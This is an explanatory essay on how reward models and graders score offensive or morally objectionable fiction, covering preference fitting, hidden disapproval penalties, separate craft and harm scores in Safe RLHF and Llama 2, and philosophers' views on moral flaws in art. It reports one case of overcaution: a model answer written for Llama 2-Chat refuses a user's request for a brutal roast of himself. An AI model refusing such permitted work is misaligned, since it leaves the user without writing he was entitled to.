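# How reward models should score offensive or morally objectionable creative writing

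## How judgements about writing become a training signal

A reward model is a program that takes in a request and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Companies use these scores to train language models. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward model is trained to imitate the choices of people who compared responses. The procedure is the same for a short story as for a cooking question. But plenty of good fiction, poetry and comedy is cruel, obscene or morally ugly, often because the person who asked for it wanted it that way, and it is not obvious how to score such writing.

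People disagree about how reward models should score offensive or morally objectionable creative writing. They also disagree about the facts: whether today's systems already mark such writing down for moral reasons, whether rewarding it makes a model behave worse elsewhere, and whether an outside test could detect the scoring error. Each of these disputes depends on some detail of how the scores are produced.

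### Collecting preference pairs

Suppose a user asks for a short story with a cruel narrator. The request, including its genre and tone, is the brief. A language model writes two stories. Story A has a vicious narrator and good prose. Story B has weaker prose and a narrator who is only a bit rude. A labeller reads both and marks one as better. The brief, the two stories and the mark make a preference pair.

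*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, and nearly half asked for generated text, a category that includes stories. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time across all kinds of task.

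OpenAI screened those contractors partly for skill at identifying potentially harmful output. It instructed them to consider biased or toxic language as well as what the user seemed to want and, during training, to put helpfulness to the user first when the two conflicted. Even so, a labeller chosen partly for skill at spotting harmful output might well hesitate over story A.

The data do not record why a labeller preferred one response. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that labellers often mark the strength of their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but that developers usually keep only which response won. A labeller who picks response B because she thinks its prose is better therefore produces the same record as one who picks B because response A disgusted him. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional labellers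 follow their instructions or their own values. In many popular public datasets, a strong language model picks the winner instead of a person.

### Fitting a reward model to the pairs

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same brief. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.95. Suppose for now that the score measures only craft, meaning how well a text is written for its brief in language, structure, character and effect. If story A scores 2.0 and story B scores 1.3, the gap is 0.7 and the formula gives A a probability of 0.67.

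The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.40 if the labeller chose A and 1.10 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Over many similar pairs, the scores settle where the formula reproduces the labellers' actual split. If labellers pick the better-written cruel story two times in three, the gap settles near 0.7 in its favour. If they pick the mild story 62% of the time, the gap settles at 0.5 in favour of the mild one, even if nobody has written a rule against cruelty.

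The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues used this property to shift their reward model's scores so that responses written by the contractors averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value. Since both texts in a pair answer the same brief, the shift can differ from brief to brief. A score of −2 for a grim story therefore means very little without the scores of other responses to the same brief.

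### Training a language model on the score

The language model now writes responses to a large stock of prompts, and training pushes up the probability of those that score well. Pushed without limit, this goes wrong. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation turns up text that scores highly and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a charge for drifting away from the model's starting point. Lambert gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

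average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

The model in training assigns probability π(y) to a text y, and a frozen copy made before training began assigns it π₀(y). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over texts that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the model in training concentrates on texts that the frozen copy would rarely produce. The drift coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

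This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. The best model gives each text its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), with a constant that makes the probabilities for each brief add up to one. For two stories the constant cancels:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If both stories start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the score gap of 0.7 becomes a ratio of exp(1.4), so the trained model writes story A about four times as often as story B. At a β of 0.1, the ratio would exceed a thousand to one. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a modest gap in score can become a large gap in how often the model writes each story.

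Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. Lambert explains that this method implicitly fits a reward model, so whatever influenced the labellers' choices still affects the language model.

### Scalar models, generative models, judges and rubrics

The reward model in the example is a scalar reward model, which outputs a number without reasons. Some papers call this type sequence-based or a sequence classifier. It scores each text separately, and the scores are compared afterwards.

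A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, usually comparing two texts. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes one for stories that assesses narrative coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then picks the better continuation. Developers train these models specifically to judge writing, using preference data or reasoning from a stronger model.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade. Under a well-known prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge must compare responses impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt does not mention morality, so any moral reaction in the verdict comes from the judge model's training.

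A rubric is a written list of criteria for a grader to apply, often specific to one prompt and often written by a language model. Lambert gives an example with ten criteria for a request for five obscure museum artefacts. They range from hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture) to looser principles such as engaging language. A rubric for the cruel narrator could require that the cruelty stay consistent. It could also deduct points for the cruelty, and anyone could then see the deduction. Disapproval can still affect the score through the looser criteria, because the model applying the rubric has to decide what counts as engaging.

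Researchers have not settled which kind of grader best tracks literary taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested graders on subjective writing preferences in two languages. The scalar models averaged 52.7% accuracy, statistically no better than chance, and models that reasoned first did substantially better. *UniCreative* (2026) also favours generative grading, with criteria written for each request. But in *Writing-Zero* (2025), a scalar model built for writing reached 64.7% on cultural and creative writing, against 57.5% for a generative model with much less training data. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which covers many kinds of long text besides creative writing, also found that generative models did worse overall. The training data may well matter more than the type of grader. *LitBench* (2025) is useful for testing this on fiction because it tests scalar models, generative models and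 LLM judges on pairs of stories.

### Depiction, endorsement and harm outside the story

"Offensive content" runs together things that a grader could treat quite differently.

A work can depict wrongdoing without endorsing it, which would mean that the work itself approves of the wrongdoing. A novel narrated by a murderer depicts murder, perhaps in detail and in the murderer's own admiring voice. The narrator's approval does not establish that the novel endorses murder, because a story can appall readers even when its narrator gloats. To judge endorsement, a grader has to consider the whole work, including its irony, and readers will sometimes disagree.

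Outside harm is harm that a text could cause in the real world. If a fictional murderer explains a working method for making a poison, readers can use it too. If a comic monologue heaps abuse on a real private person, it can hurt that person. Neither harm depends on whether the piece endorses anything, and a nasty story that sides with its villain may contain nothing anyone could use. In borderline cases, such as a story written to recruit for a violent movement, the endorsement is itself the means of doing harm.

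The InstructGPT project recorded something close to these distinctions. When its contractors evaluated finished models, they used separate labels for violent content, for encouraging or failing to discourage violence, and for harmful advice. The second label is a poor fit for fiction. A story that depicts a beating without comment has "failed to discourage" it, so the label would cover depiction as well as endorsement. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked contractors to judge whether text was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The labels were part of the evaluation, whereas the reward model's loss used only the rankings, which combined all of these considerations into a single judgement of better or worse. The section "The view that craft and moral acceptability need separate scores" discusses whether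 harm should have its own score.

### The disapproval penalty

The disapproval penalty is the score a text loses because of its moral content alone. It can be measured with two responses to the same brief, only one of which contains morally objectionable material. Both must be equally well written, follow the brief equally well, and be incapable of doing harm outside the story. The penalty for that pair is the score of the unobjectionable response minus the score of the objectionable one. A grader's penalty on a class of briefs is the average over many such pairs.

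*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measures a reward model's bias towards an attribute as the average extra reward it gives to responses with the attribute over otherwise similar responses without it. The researchers make these pairs by asking language models from three companies to rewrite a response with as few changes as possible. The disapproval penalty adapts this measure by using moral content as the attribute and reversing the sign.

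Now suppose the grader applies a penalty of 1.2 to story A. Nothing about the stories has changed.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 1.2 on A |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (cruel, better written) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Score of B (mild, weaker) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Probability that A is preferred | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Ratio of A to B after training, β = 0.5 | about 4 to 1 | about 1 to 2.7 |

If these were the only two stories the model could write, a user who asked for a cruel narrator would get the mild, weaker one about 73% of the time. The penalty cuts the odds of A by a factor of eleven, which is exp(1.2/0.5). A smaller penalty of 0.5 would leave A with the higher score but would still cut its odds after training from about 4 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1.

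An observer who has only the scores, however, sees 0.8 for the cruel story and 1.3 for the mild one, and cannot recover the 1.2. A grader with no moral reaction would give the same two scores if it judged the cruel story to be worse written, with a craft of 0.8. Rewriting that story without the cruelty does not settle the matter by itself, because this brief asked for cruelty. The gentler version follows the brief less well, so the two texts differ in more than moral content. "How audits can detect a penalty for moral content" covers tests meant to get around this problem.

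Graders also respond to surface features of the text, which could lower a dark story's score by accident. Wang and colleagues examined Skywork-V2-8B, which led a prominent reward-model ranking at the time. On questions about the assistant's political opinions, extra spaces between words raised the reward by 0.91 on average in one round of their search. Small spelling errors lowered it by 0.40 and repeated words by 0.76. The responses were not stories, and the effects varied with the topic of the prompt. But if they carry over to fiction, a story whose brutal narrator repeats himself and misspells words would lose points for his style, and a loss of 0.76 would erase story A's lead.

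Individual words can have a similar effect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every item in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. Models with similar training ranked the words quite differently, common words tended to score too high, and references to some identity groups scored systematically low, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful output. A story could lose points for naming such a group, regardless of how it treats the character. One model gave "love" 4.3 and "massacres" −9.3. The low score for "massacres" may partly reflect moral disapproval, but the word is also a very bad answer to the question.

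## The view that craft and moral acceptability need separate scores

A single score cannot show whether story A, the cruel one from the opening section, lost points for its prose or for its cruelty. On this view, a grader should give every story two scores, one for craft and one for moral acceptability. Each score should be based on its own labels, and the developer should write down the rule for combining them.

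Suppose story A scores 0.7 higher than story B on craft but is crueller. Half the labellers ignore the cruelty, and the other half privately take off 1.2 for it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first half prefer A 67% of the time and the second half 38%, which averages 52%. A reward model fitted to these choices learns a gap of only about 0.09 in A's favour, so it has picked up a penalty of about 0.6 for the cruelty. Nobody chose that figure, and it would change if the company hired different labellers. Asking about craft and moral acceptability separately could avoid the problem, because both groups might well agree that A is both better written and nastier.

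Separate scores also let developers choose how much the moral score counts. A tool for horror writers could ignore it unless a text is dangerous, while a homework helper for children could give it a lot of weight, and neither would need new labels. If a novelist complains about a low mark, the developer can check which score caused it.

Some philosophers deny that craft and moral acceptability are separable ("The view that moral flaws can be flaws in the writing"). Even if they are, scoring them separately has to work in practice, and nearly all the evidence on that comes from chatbots answering questions. The two scores in that evidence are usually helpfulness and harmlessness, and very little of the text is fiction.

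### One preference model for two kinds of data

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected separate labels early on but trained a single preference model on them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of conversation. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The core dataset had 44,000 comparisons of the first kind and 42,000 of the second. The crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Red-teaming included both trying to get help with a bank robbery and trying to get the model to use toxic language, so the harmfulness label already mixed real-world harm with offensiveness.

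Preference models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. They systematically picked the wrong response, as one would expect if the helpful response to a bank robber is the harmful one. A model trained on a mixture of the two learned to handle both, and larger models depended less on the exact proportions.

This success counts somewhat against the claim that one score is not enough. But the conversation often gave the mixed model enough information to apply the right standard, since a request for robbery advice is easy to distinguish from a request for a cover letter. A request for a cruel narrator is harder to classify because it resembles both an ordinary writing task and an attempt to provoke toxic language. The comparisons could also still be used separately, and in *Constitutional AI* (2022) Anthropic trained its starting models on the helpfulness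 data alone.

### Reward and cost in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept the two judgements apart for longer. Their raters first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and marked the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example of a question about how to become a serial killer, an answer with well-organised instructions wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness.

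The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model r, with the loss from the opening section. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model c, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers. Its loss for a pair has two extra terms:

loss = −log σ(c(worse) − c(better)) − log σ(s(worse) × c(worse)) − log σ(s(better) × c(better))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), "worse" is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an answer that raters marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The extra terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and harmful answers, whereas a reward of zero has no particular meaning.

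Ideally, the language model would earn as much reward as possible while every response stayed at or below zero cost. Training cannot guarantee that for every response, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] + d ≤ 0

E stands for the average over prompts and the model's responses. The researchers set d by hand. It was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two, so in the later rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price on harm, λ:

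minimise over the language model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −E[r] + λ(E[c] + d)

Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. The first step holds λ fixed and adjusts the model to raise r − λc, with a penalty for drift as before. The second raises λ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers it if the average is under. After three rounds, the share of responses that human raters marked harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts, many of which were about dangerous topics. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable λ did.

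The most direct evidence on separate labelling comes from the same project. Raters agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When a comparable exercise asked for one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. If these figures count how often two raters picked the same answer, random choices would produce 50% agreement. On that reading, agreement was 23% of the way from chance to full agreement for the single question, 33% for safety and 38% for helpfulness. Agreement with the researchers also dropped, from at least 90% to below 80%, but that comparison is less informative because 90% was the pass mark for a batch of separate labels.

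Higher agreement shows that raters found the narrower questions easier to answer consistently, but not that they kept the two judgements apart. If a nasty story disgusts every rater, they may all agree that its prose is bad, and the craft label then includes a penalty for the story's content. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled" preferences, so they wrote two guides to help. They did not test whether raters can judge craft and moral acceptability separately in fiction.

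### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta used a simpler rule in 2023 for Llama 2-Chat, its openly released chat model. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used only one of the two scores for any given response:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, training used the safety score.
- If the safety score was below 0.15, training also used the safety score, whatever the prompt.
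- In all other cases, training used the helpfulness score.

Both scores ran from 0 to 1 at this stage. Meta then converted the selected score p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and rescaled the results. The rule can be applied to the two stories without the rescaling, using their craft scores in place of helpfulness scores. Story B's safety score is 0.90 throughout.

| Brief | Safety score of A | Final score of A | Final score of B | Result |
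|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tagged | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.3 | A ahead by 0.7 |
| Not tagged | 0.10 | −2.2 | 1.3 | B ahead by 3.5 |
| Tagged | 0.20 | −1.4 | 2.2 | B ahead by 3.6 |

In the first row, the moral score has no effect and the better-written story wins, as someone who wants separate scores would hope. In the second row, story A loses more than four points because its safety score is slightly lower. In the third, craft has no effect, so the outcome depends on whether somebody tagged a request for a cruel narrator as a safety prompt.

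The second row also compares a safety score for A with a helpfulness score for B, and the two scales may not match. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score would not change the rankings within the helpfulness model, but it could change which story wins here. The zero point in Safe RLHF's cost model avoids part of this problem by fixing where the limit lies, but it does not determine how many points of reward should offset one point of cost.

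Meta picked 0.15 using its safety test set, where 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe by Meta's labels. The threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses. Unsafe responses were common in this data because Meta had told annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts. Dangerous material is probably much rarer in ordinary fiction, so a larger share of the flagged stories would be false alarms.

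Meta's separation of helpfulness from safety was also incomplete. It mixed safety comparisons into the helpfulness model's training data, and that model picked the preferred response in 62.8% of the safety test pairs, close to the safety model's 64.5%. The gap was much larger on the helpfulness test, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. A story could therefore lose points for cruelty in the helpfulness score as well as the safety score.

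### Can one model judge both?

Meta suggested that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may confuse a reward model that has to learn both. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, found some support for this. They tested 19 graders, including LLM judges, on pairs of responses that differed in helpfulness or in harmlessness, mostly using GPT-4's ratings as the answer key. Starling-RM-34B was among the best at harmlessness but only moderate at helpfulness, and Eurus-RM-7B was the reverse. Among the ten strongest graders overall, the rank correlation between the two abilities was −0.57, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

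The choice of graders explains part of this result. A grader that is weak on one ability can reach the top ten only by being strong on the other, which lowers the correlation even if the two abilities are unrelated. Across all 19 graders, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.67, so graders that were better at one ability were usually better at the other. The correlation among the ten graders with the highest overall scores also depends on the test. It is close to zero when the grader only has to pick the better of two responses, and strongly negative when it has to rank a good response above several worse ones. RMB gives developers a reason to measure the two abilities separately, but it is weak evidence that one model cannot be good at both.

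Adding more scores does not solve the problem on its own, either. A multi-attribute reward model rates a response on several qualities, then combines the ratings. Zhou and colleagues point out that the qualities in existing work tend to be parts of a single goal, as correctness and verbosity are parts of helpfulness, and do not include values that conflict. ArmoRM, a model of this type, ranked seventh of the 19 models on helpfulness and fourteenth on harmlessness when results from the benchmark's two kinds of test were averaged.

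### Finer labels and adjustable weights

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later made the harm labels more detailed. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, they released 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief and can be put right without outside help, while severe harm is widespread and lasting. The levels draw partly on film and game ratings, which are a useful comparison for fiction because a film's age rating warns viewers about its content, while critics judge its quality separately.

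The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and some with a single overall label. Ji and colleagues trained three language models on each kind and compared them with the untuned originals. With single labels, the trained models won 81% to 84% of comparisons on helpfulness and 86% to 89% on harmlessness. With separate labels, they won 87% to 88% on helpfulness and 87% to 94% on harmlessness. Either the labels or the training method could explain the improvement, because the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning for the single labels and Safe RLHF for the separate ones.

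A method from 2025 postpones the combination until after training. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train one copy of a model to prefer helpful responses and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer unhelpful ones. Subtracting the second copy's internal parameters from the first's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness. They make another for harmlessness in the same way, then add both to the base model:

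θ = θ(base) + η₁ × helpfulness vector + η₂ × harmlessness vector

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and a user can change the weights η₁ and η₂ in seconds without retraining. With both weights at 1, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness, compared with 1.58 and 5.44 for Safe RLHF. Neither method did better on both measures, so the result does not settle which is better overall. A horror writer could lower η₂ to allow a crueller narrator, but that weight covers every kind of harm in the training data, so lowering it may also make the model more willing to give dangerous advice.

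A rubric written for each request, as in the 2026 work *UniCreative*, could likewise put craft and harm on separate lines.

### Helpfulness is not craft

None of these systems scores craft as the opening section defines it. In Safe RLHF, helpfulness means the clarity, relevance and quality of an answer. Clarity is often a virtue in fiction, but a good story may confuse the reader on purpose. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to reward honesty and said that lying isn't helpful, which suits advice much better than a story whose narrator lies.

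To score craft and moral acceptability separately in fiction, a developer would need new labels from people who can judge stories and a model that can learn from them. The model may be harder to get, since scalar models performed near chance in *Beyond Correctness*. If the craft score is mostly noise, a reliable moral score will decide many close comparisons even when the developer gives it a small weight. Separate scores would at least let the developer detect this problem by measuring the accuracy of each one.

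### Someone still has to set the exchange rate

Training needs a single ranking of responses, so the two scores come together in the end. Suppose Safe RLHF's cost model gives story A a cost of +1 and story B a cost of −1. With rewards of 2.0 and 1.3, the difference in r − λc is:

(2.0 − λ) − (1.3 + λ) = 0.7 − 2λ

Story A wins only if λ is below 0.35. At λ = 0.6 it trails by 0.5, as it did under the hidden penalty of 1.2. Separate scores keep the penalty but let a developer see it and calculate it as λ times the difference between the stories' cost scores.

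Safe RLHF also applies one λ to the whole training set, fiction included, and adjusts it according to the average cost. If the model gives many harmful answers about weapons, λ rises, and story A loses more points even though the story hasn't changed. Once the model answers those questions safely, λ falls and cruelty in fiction loses fewer points. A developer could fix this by keeping a separate λ and a separate limit for creative briefs, but would then have to decide what the limit should be. It could come from the developer's written rules on permitted content ("The view that the score should follow rules on what the model may write").

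A limit on each response's cost-model score would suit fiction better than a penalty weighed against craft. Stories under the limit would compete on craft alone, as story A does in the first row of the Llama 2 table, and stories over it would be ruled out however good their prose. This removes the need to decide how much cruelty good prose can offset, but the results would depend heavily on where the limit is set and how accurate the cost model is near it.

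### What the cost labels count as harm

A cost model learns whatever its labellers treat as harmful. The 14 categories in Safe RLHF include vulgar language, explicit sexual material, cruelty to animals, and "morally or ethically wrong conduct" such as lying. The category descriptions do not distinguish a story that depicts cruelty from an answer that recommends it, although raters are supposed to ask whether an answer poses a risk, and a careful rater might decide that a lying character poses none. RMB's definition of violent crime covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes, so a story could depict them without meeting the definition. But its definition of sexual content covers any response that contains erotica, and this is the largest harm category in the benchmark, with 177 of 1,021 prompts.

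Comedy can run into the same problem. When a user asked for a brutal, sweary roast of himself, one of Meta's annotators wrote a refusal as the model answer for Llama 2-Chat, on the grounds that vulgar language and deliberately hurting someone's feelings are never acceptable. Meta presents the refusal as an example of safety, although the user was the roast's only target. The refusal was a demonstration for the language model to copy and did not train the safety reward model directly. But a cost model whose labellers shared that attitude would give the roast a high cost and be counted as accurate. Safe RLHF's combined cost model matched its raters' safe-or-harmful labels 85.83% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the raters were right about fiction.

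In such a system, the error is in the cost score instead of a single overall score. This is some progress, because a developer can relabel the cost data without changing the craft data. If labellers counted only harm outside the story, stories A and B might both get a cost of −1. The costs would then cancel and A would win by 0.7 for any λ, while a story containing a working recipe for poison would still exceed the limit. The hardest texts to label would be ones like the recruitment story in the opening section, where a rater cannot judge the harm without judging the endorsement.

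## The view that moral flaws can be flaws in the writing

Scoring craft and moral acceptability separately makes sense only if the two are separate. Many philosophers of art think they sometimes aren't, because the moral attitude a story takes can make it a worse story. If they are right, a grader told to score only craft should sometimes take points off for that attitude. This deduction would not be a disapproval penalty as defined earlier, because the story would be less well written.

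The debate is about novels, films and jokes, so it is more directly relevant to fiction than the chatbot evidence is. But it consists of arguments and examples rather than experiments, and these philosophers were not writing about reward models, so applying their views to a grader requires inference.

Suppose the cruel narrator of story A is a landlord who boasts about evicting an old man from his flat in January. The prose is good and the landlord is funny. The ironic and endorsing versions describe the eviction and the insults in exactly the same words. In the ironic version, the landlord mentions that his dinner guests stop laughing and his daughter leaves the table, but he doesn't understand why, so readers see a cruelty in him that he can't see himself. In the endorsing version, the guests roar with laughter, the old man is merely ridiculous, and the whole story encourages readers to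 enjoy his humiliation and agree that poor tenants deserve it.

### Hume and the limits of sympathy

The modern debate goes back to Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume argues that a good critic sets prejudice aside, takes up the position of the intended audience and judges a work by how well it serves its purpose. Such a critic won't fault an old poem for having princesses who fetch their own water, and will forgive most outdated theories and pagan theology.

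Hume thinks a poem that describes vicious conduct without marking it as blameworthy has a real deformity, even if the customs of the time excuse the poet. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he writes. But he doesn't think a moral flaw ruins a work. He calls two French tragedies very fine while complaining that religious bigotry disfigures both.

Hume's remark describes both an inability and a refusal, which philosophers now discuss as imaginative resistance. Readers will readily imagine a dragon, but many balk when a story requires them to accept that an act they find vile was right. TheCollector's popular account of Hume explains that depicting the act isn't enough to cause this resistance; the story has to present the act as morally acceptable. The ironic version doesn't do that, so readers have no reason to resist it.

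However, readers' resistance is an unreliable guide to moral flaws. Clavel-Vazquez (2018), in *Sugar and Spice, and Everything Nice*, argues that readers engage differently with male and female characters who break moral norms. A grader that copied readers' resistance might score a story about a cruel landlady below one about a cruel landlord who did the same things.

Hume's demand for marks of blame would also be a bad rule for a grader to apply literally, because a writer could satisfy it by adding a sentence of condemnation at the end of a story. Dadlez and Bicknell (2013) disagree with each other about moderate moralism, one of the modern positions, but they agree that Hume did not hold it in the full modern sense.

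### Gaut's merited-response argument

Berys Gaut calls his position ethicism. On this view, an immoral attitude in a work always counts against it aesthetically. His main argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* sets out in steps, runs roughly as follows:

1. A work shows its attitude by prescribing responses to the events it describes. A horror film prescribes fear, and a comedy prescribes amusement.
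2. Some prescribed responses are unmerited because they are unethical, and this gives the audience a reason not to respond as prescribed.
3. If the audience has such a reason, the work has failed at something it set out to do.
4. The responses that a work prescribes are relevant to its aesthetic value.
5. A work that prescribes an unethical response therefore has an aesthetic flaw.

People may still have a response that a work doesn't merit. The College of Charleston course notes *Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art* give the example of a viewer who fears a harmless character in a horror film because she resembles someone who once tormented him. His fear is real but inappropriate. Similarly, readers may well laugh at the endorsing version of the landlord story. Gaut would reply that heartless cruelty doesn't merit amusement and that the humour is flawed to that extent. The ironic version prescribes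 amusement at the landlord's self-satisfaction, and that amusement is merited.

Under ethicism, other merits can outweigh a moral flaw. Gaut accepts that some great art is morally flawed. He thinks the skill with which the Marquis de Sade's *Juliette* conveys an erotic interest in torture may be a merit, but that the book's approval of that interest is a flaw. Suppose such a flaw lowers the endorsing version's score by 0.4, from 2.0 to 1.6. The deduction is invented for this example because Gaut offers no scale. The story still scores higher than the mild story B, which scores 1.3, but the Bradley–Terry formula now gives it a 57% chance of being preferred instead of 67%.

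Ethicism also does not imply that a kinder rewrite would be better. *Art, Emotion and Ethics*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on Gaut's 2007 book, notes that on his theory any moral improvement to a particular work might make it aesthetically worse overall. The reviewer considers this flexibility both a strength and a weakness, since it also shields the theory from counterexamples. A developer applying the theory would know that a moral flaw should lower the score, but not by how much.

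Gaut gives graders no reason to mark down a story for cruel subject matter. He distinguishes describing evil from embracing it, and only embracing it counts against a work. He also doesn't claim that immoral art makes people worse, so his argument can't justify marking a story down for its effects on readers.

### Carroll's moderate moralism

Noël Carroll defends the weaker claim that a moral flaw is sometimes an aesthetic flaw, namely when it blocks uptake by preventing the audience from responding in the way the work requires. In *Architecture, Art, and Moderate Moralism*, Carroll (2016) imagines a tragedy in which Phalaris, a tyrant who supposedly roasted prisoners alive inside a bronze bull, slips into the bull while trying to push Mother Teresa in. A tragedy requires the audience to pity its hero, but this audience is more likely to cheer. The playwright's misjudgement of what Phalaris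 deserves has therefore also spoiled the design of the play.

The endorsing version works only if readers laugh along with the landlord. If its cruelty stops them, Carroll counts that as a flaw in the story. He means readers who try to laugh and can't, not those who take offence and refuse to try. He compares the first group to a driver who presses the accelerator and finds it jammed, and the second to one who puts on the brakes, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

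Matthew Kieran's *In Defence of the Ethical Evaluation of Narrative Art* (2001) quotes Carroll as holding that a moral flaw can count as an aesthetic flaw even when actual audiences enjoy the work, provided that it could spoil the response of morally sensitive ones. Oliver Conolly objects that morally sensitive audiences will always react against immoral attitudes, so moral flaws would always be aesthetic flaws, not just sometimes, and Carroll's view would become the same as Gaut's.

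Reward models learn from labellers, who may not be the readers Carroll has in mind. Some labellers may be holding back their response to the writing, and their labels won't show this.

### Whether the moral flaw is the aesthetic flaw

Two of Carroll's critics, James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean, accept that works of art can be immoral but deny that this ever makes them aesthetically worse, a view they call moderate autonomism. They split Carroll's argument into two. For the landlord, the first argument would be that the endorsing version is morally flawed because its perspective is immoral and it invites readers to share that perspective. The second would be that this version is aesthetically flawed because its perspective is immoral and this stops readers from laughing, so it fails as a comedy. Both arguments use the immoral perspective as a premise, but that premise alone doesn't establish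 either flaw.

Carroll replied that it needn't be enough, as long as it is central to explaining both flaws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply convincing. Stear's *Fatal Prescription* illustrates the worry behind the objection with a man who sets off a motion sensor by dancing the Macarena. The sensor went off because he moved, and which dance he was doing doesn't matter. Similarly, the aesthetic flaw may be only that the audience doesn't laugh, whether the cause is cruelty or bad timing.

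A grader could largely ignore this dispute, because both sides take points off when cruelty stops a piece from being funny. They disagree about the score only when ordinary readers laugh and morally sensitive ones couldn't. Gaut, unlike either side, would deduct something even if every reader laughed.

Stear mainly criticizes Gaut, whose argument he thinks depends on an ambiguity in the word "prescribe". A work may attempt to elicit a response to its fictional events, or it may endorse that response to real events of the same kind. A horror comedy, for example, attempts to elicit laughter at a beheading without endorsing laughter at real ones. Stear argues that endorsing an unethical response makes a work morally flawed, but only the attempt to elicit the response affects whether the work succeeds aesthetically. If "prescribe" means both at once, Gaut's argument is sound but shows only that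 a work can have two flaws. A work could be immoral because it advocates genocide and dull for an unrelated reason.

Gaut and Stear disagree about an imaginary version of *Fargo*, the Coen brothers' film with a darkly comic scene in which a killer feeds a body into a woodchipper. The imaginary version dwells lovingly on the agony, as if to recommend murder as fun. Gaut thinks the endorsement would make the film less funny. Stear agrees that it would probably be less funny, but because the presentation had changed. On his account, the endorsing version of the landlord story might be the weaker comedy simply because it loses the guests' awkward silence.

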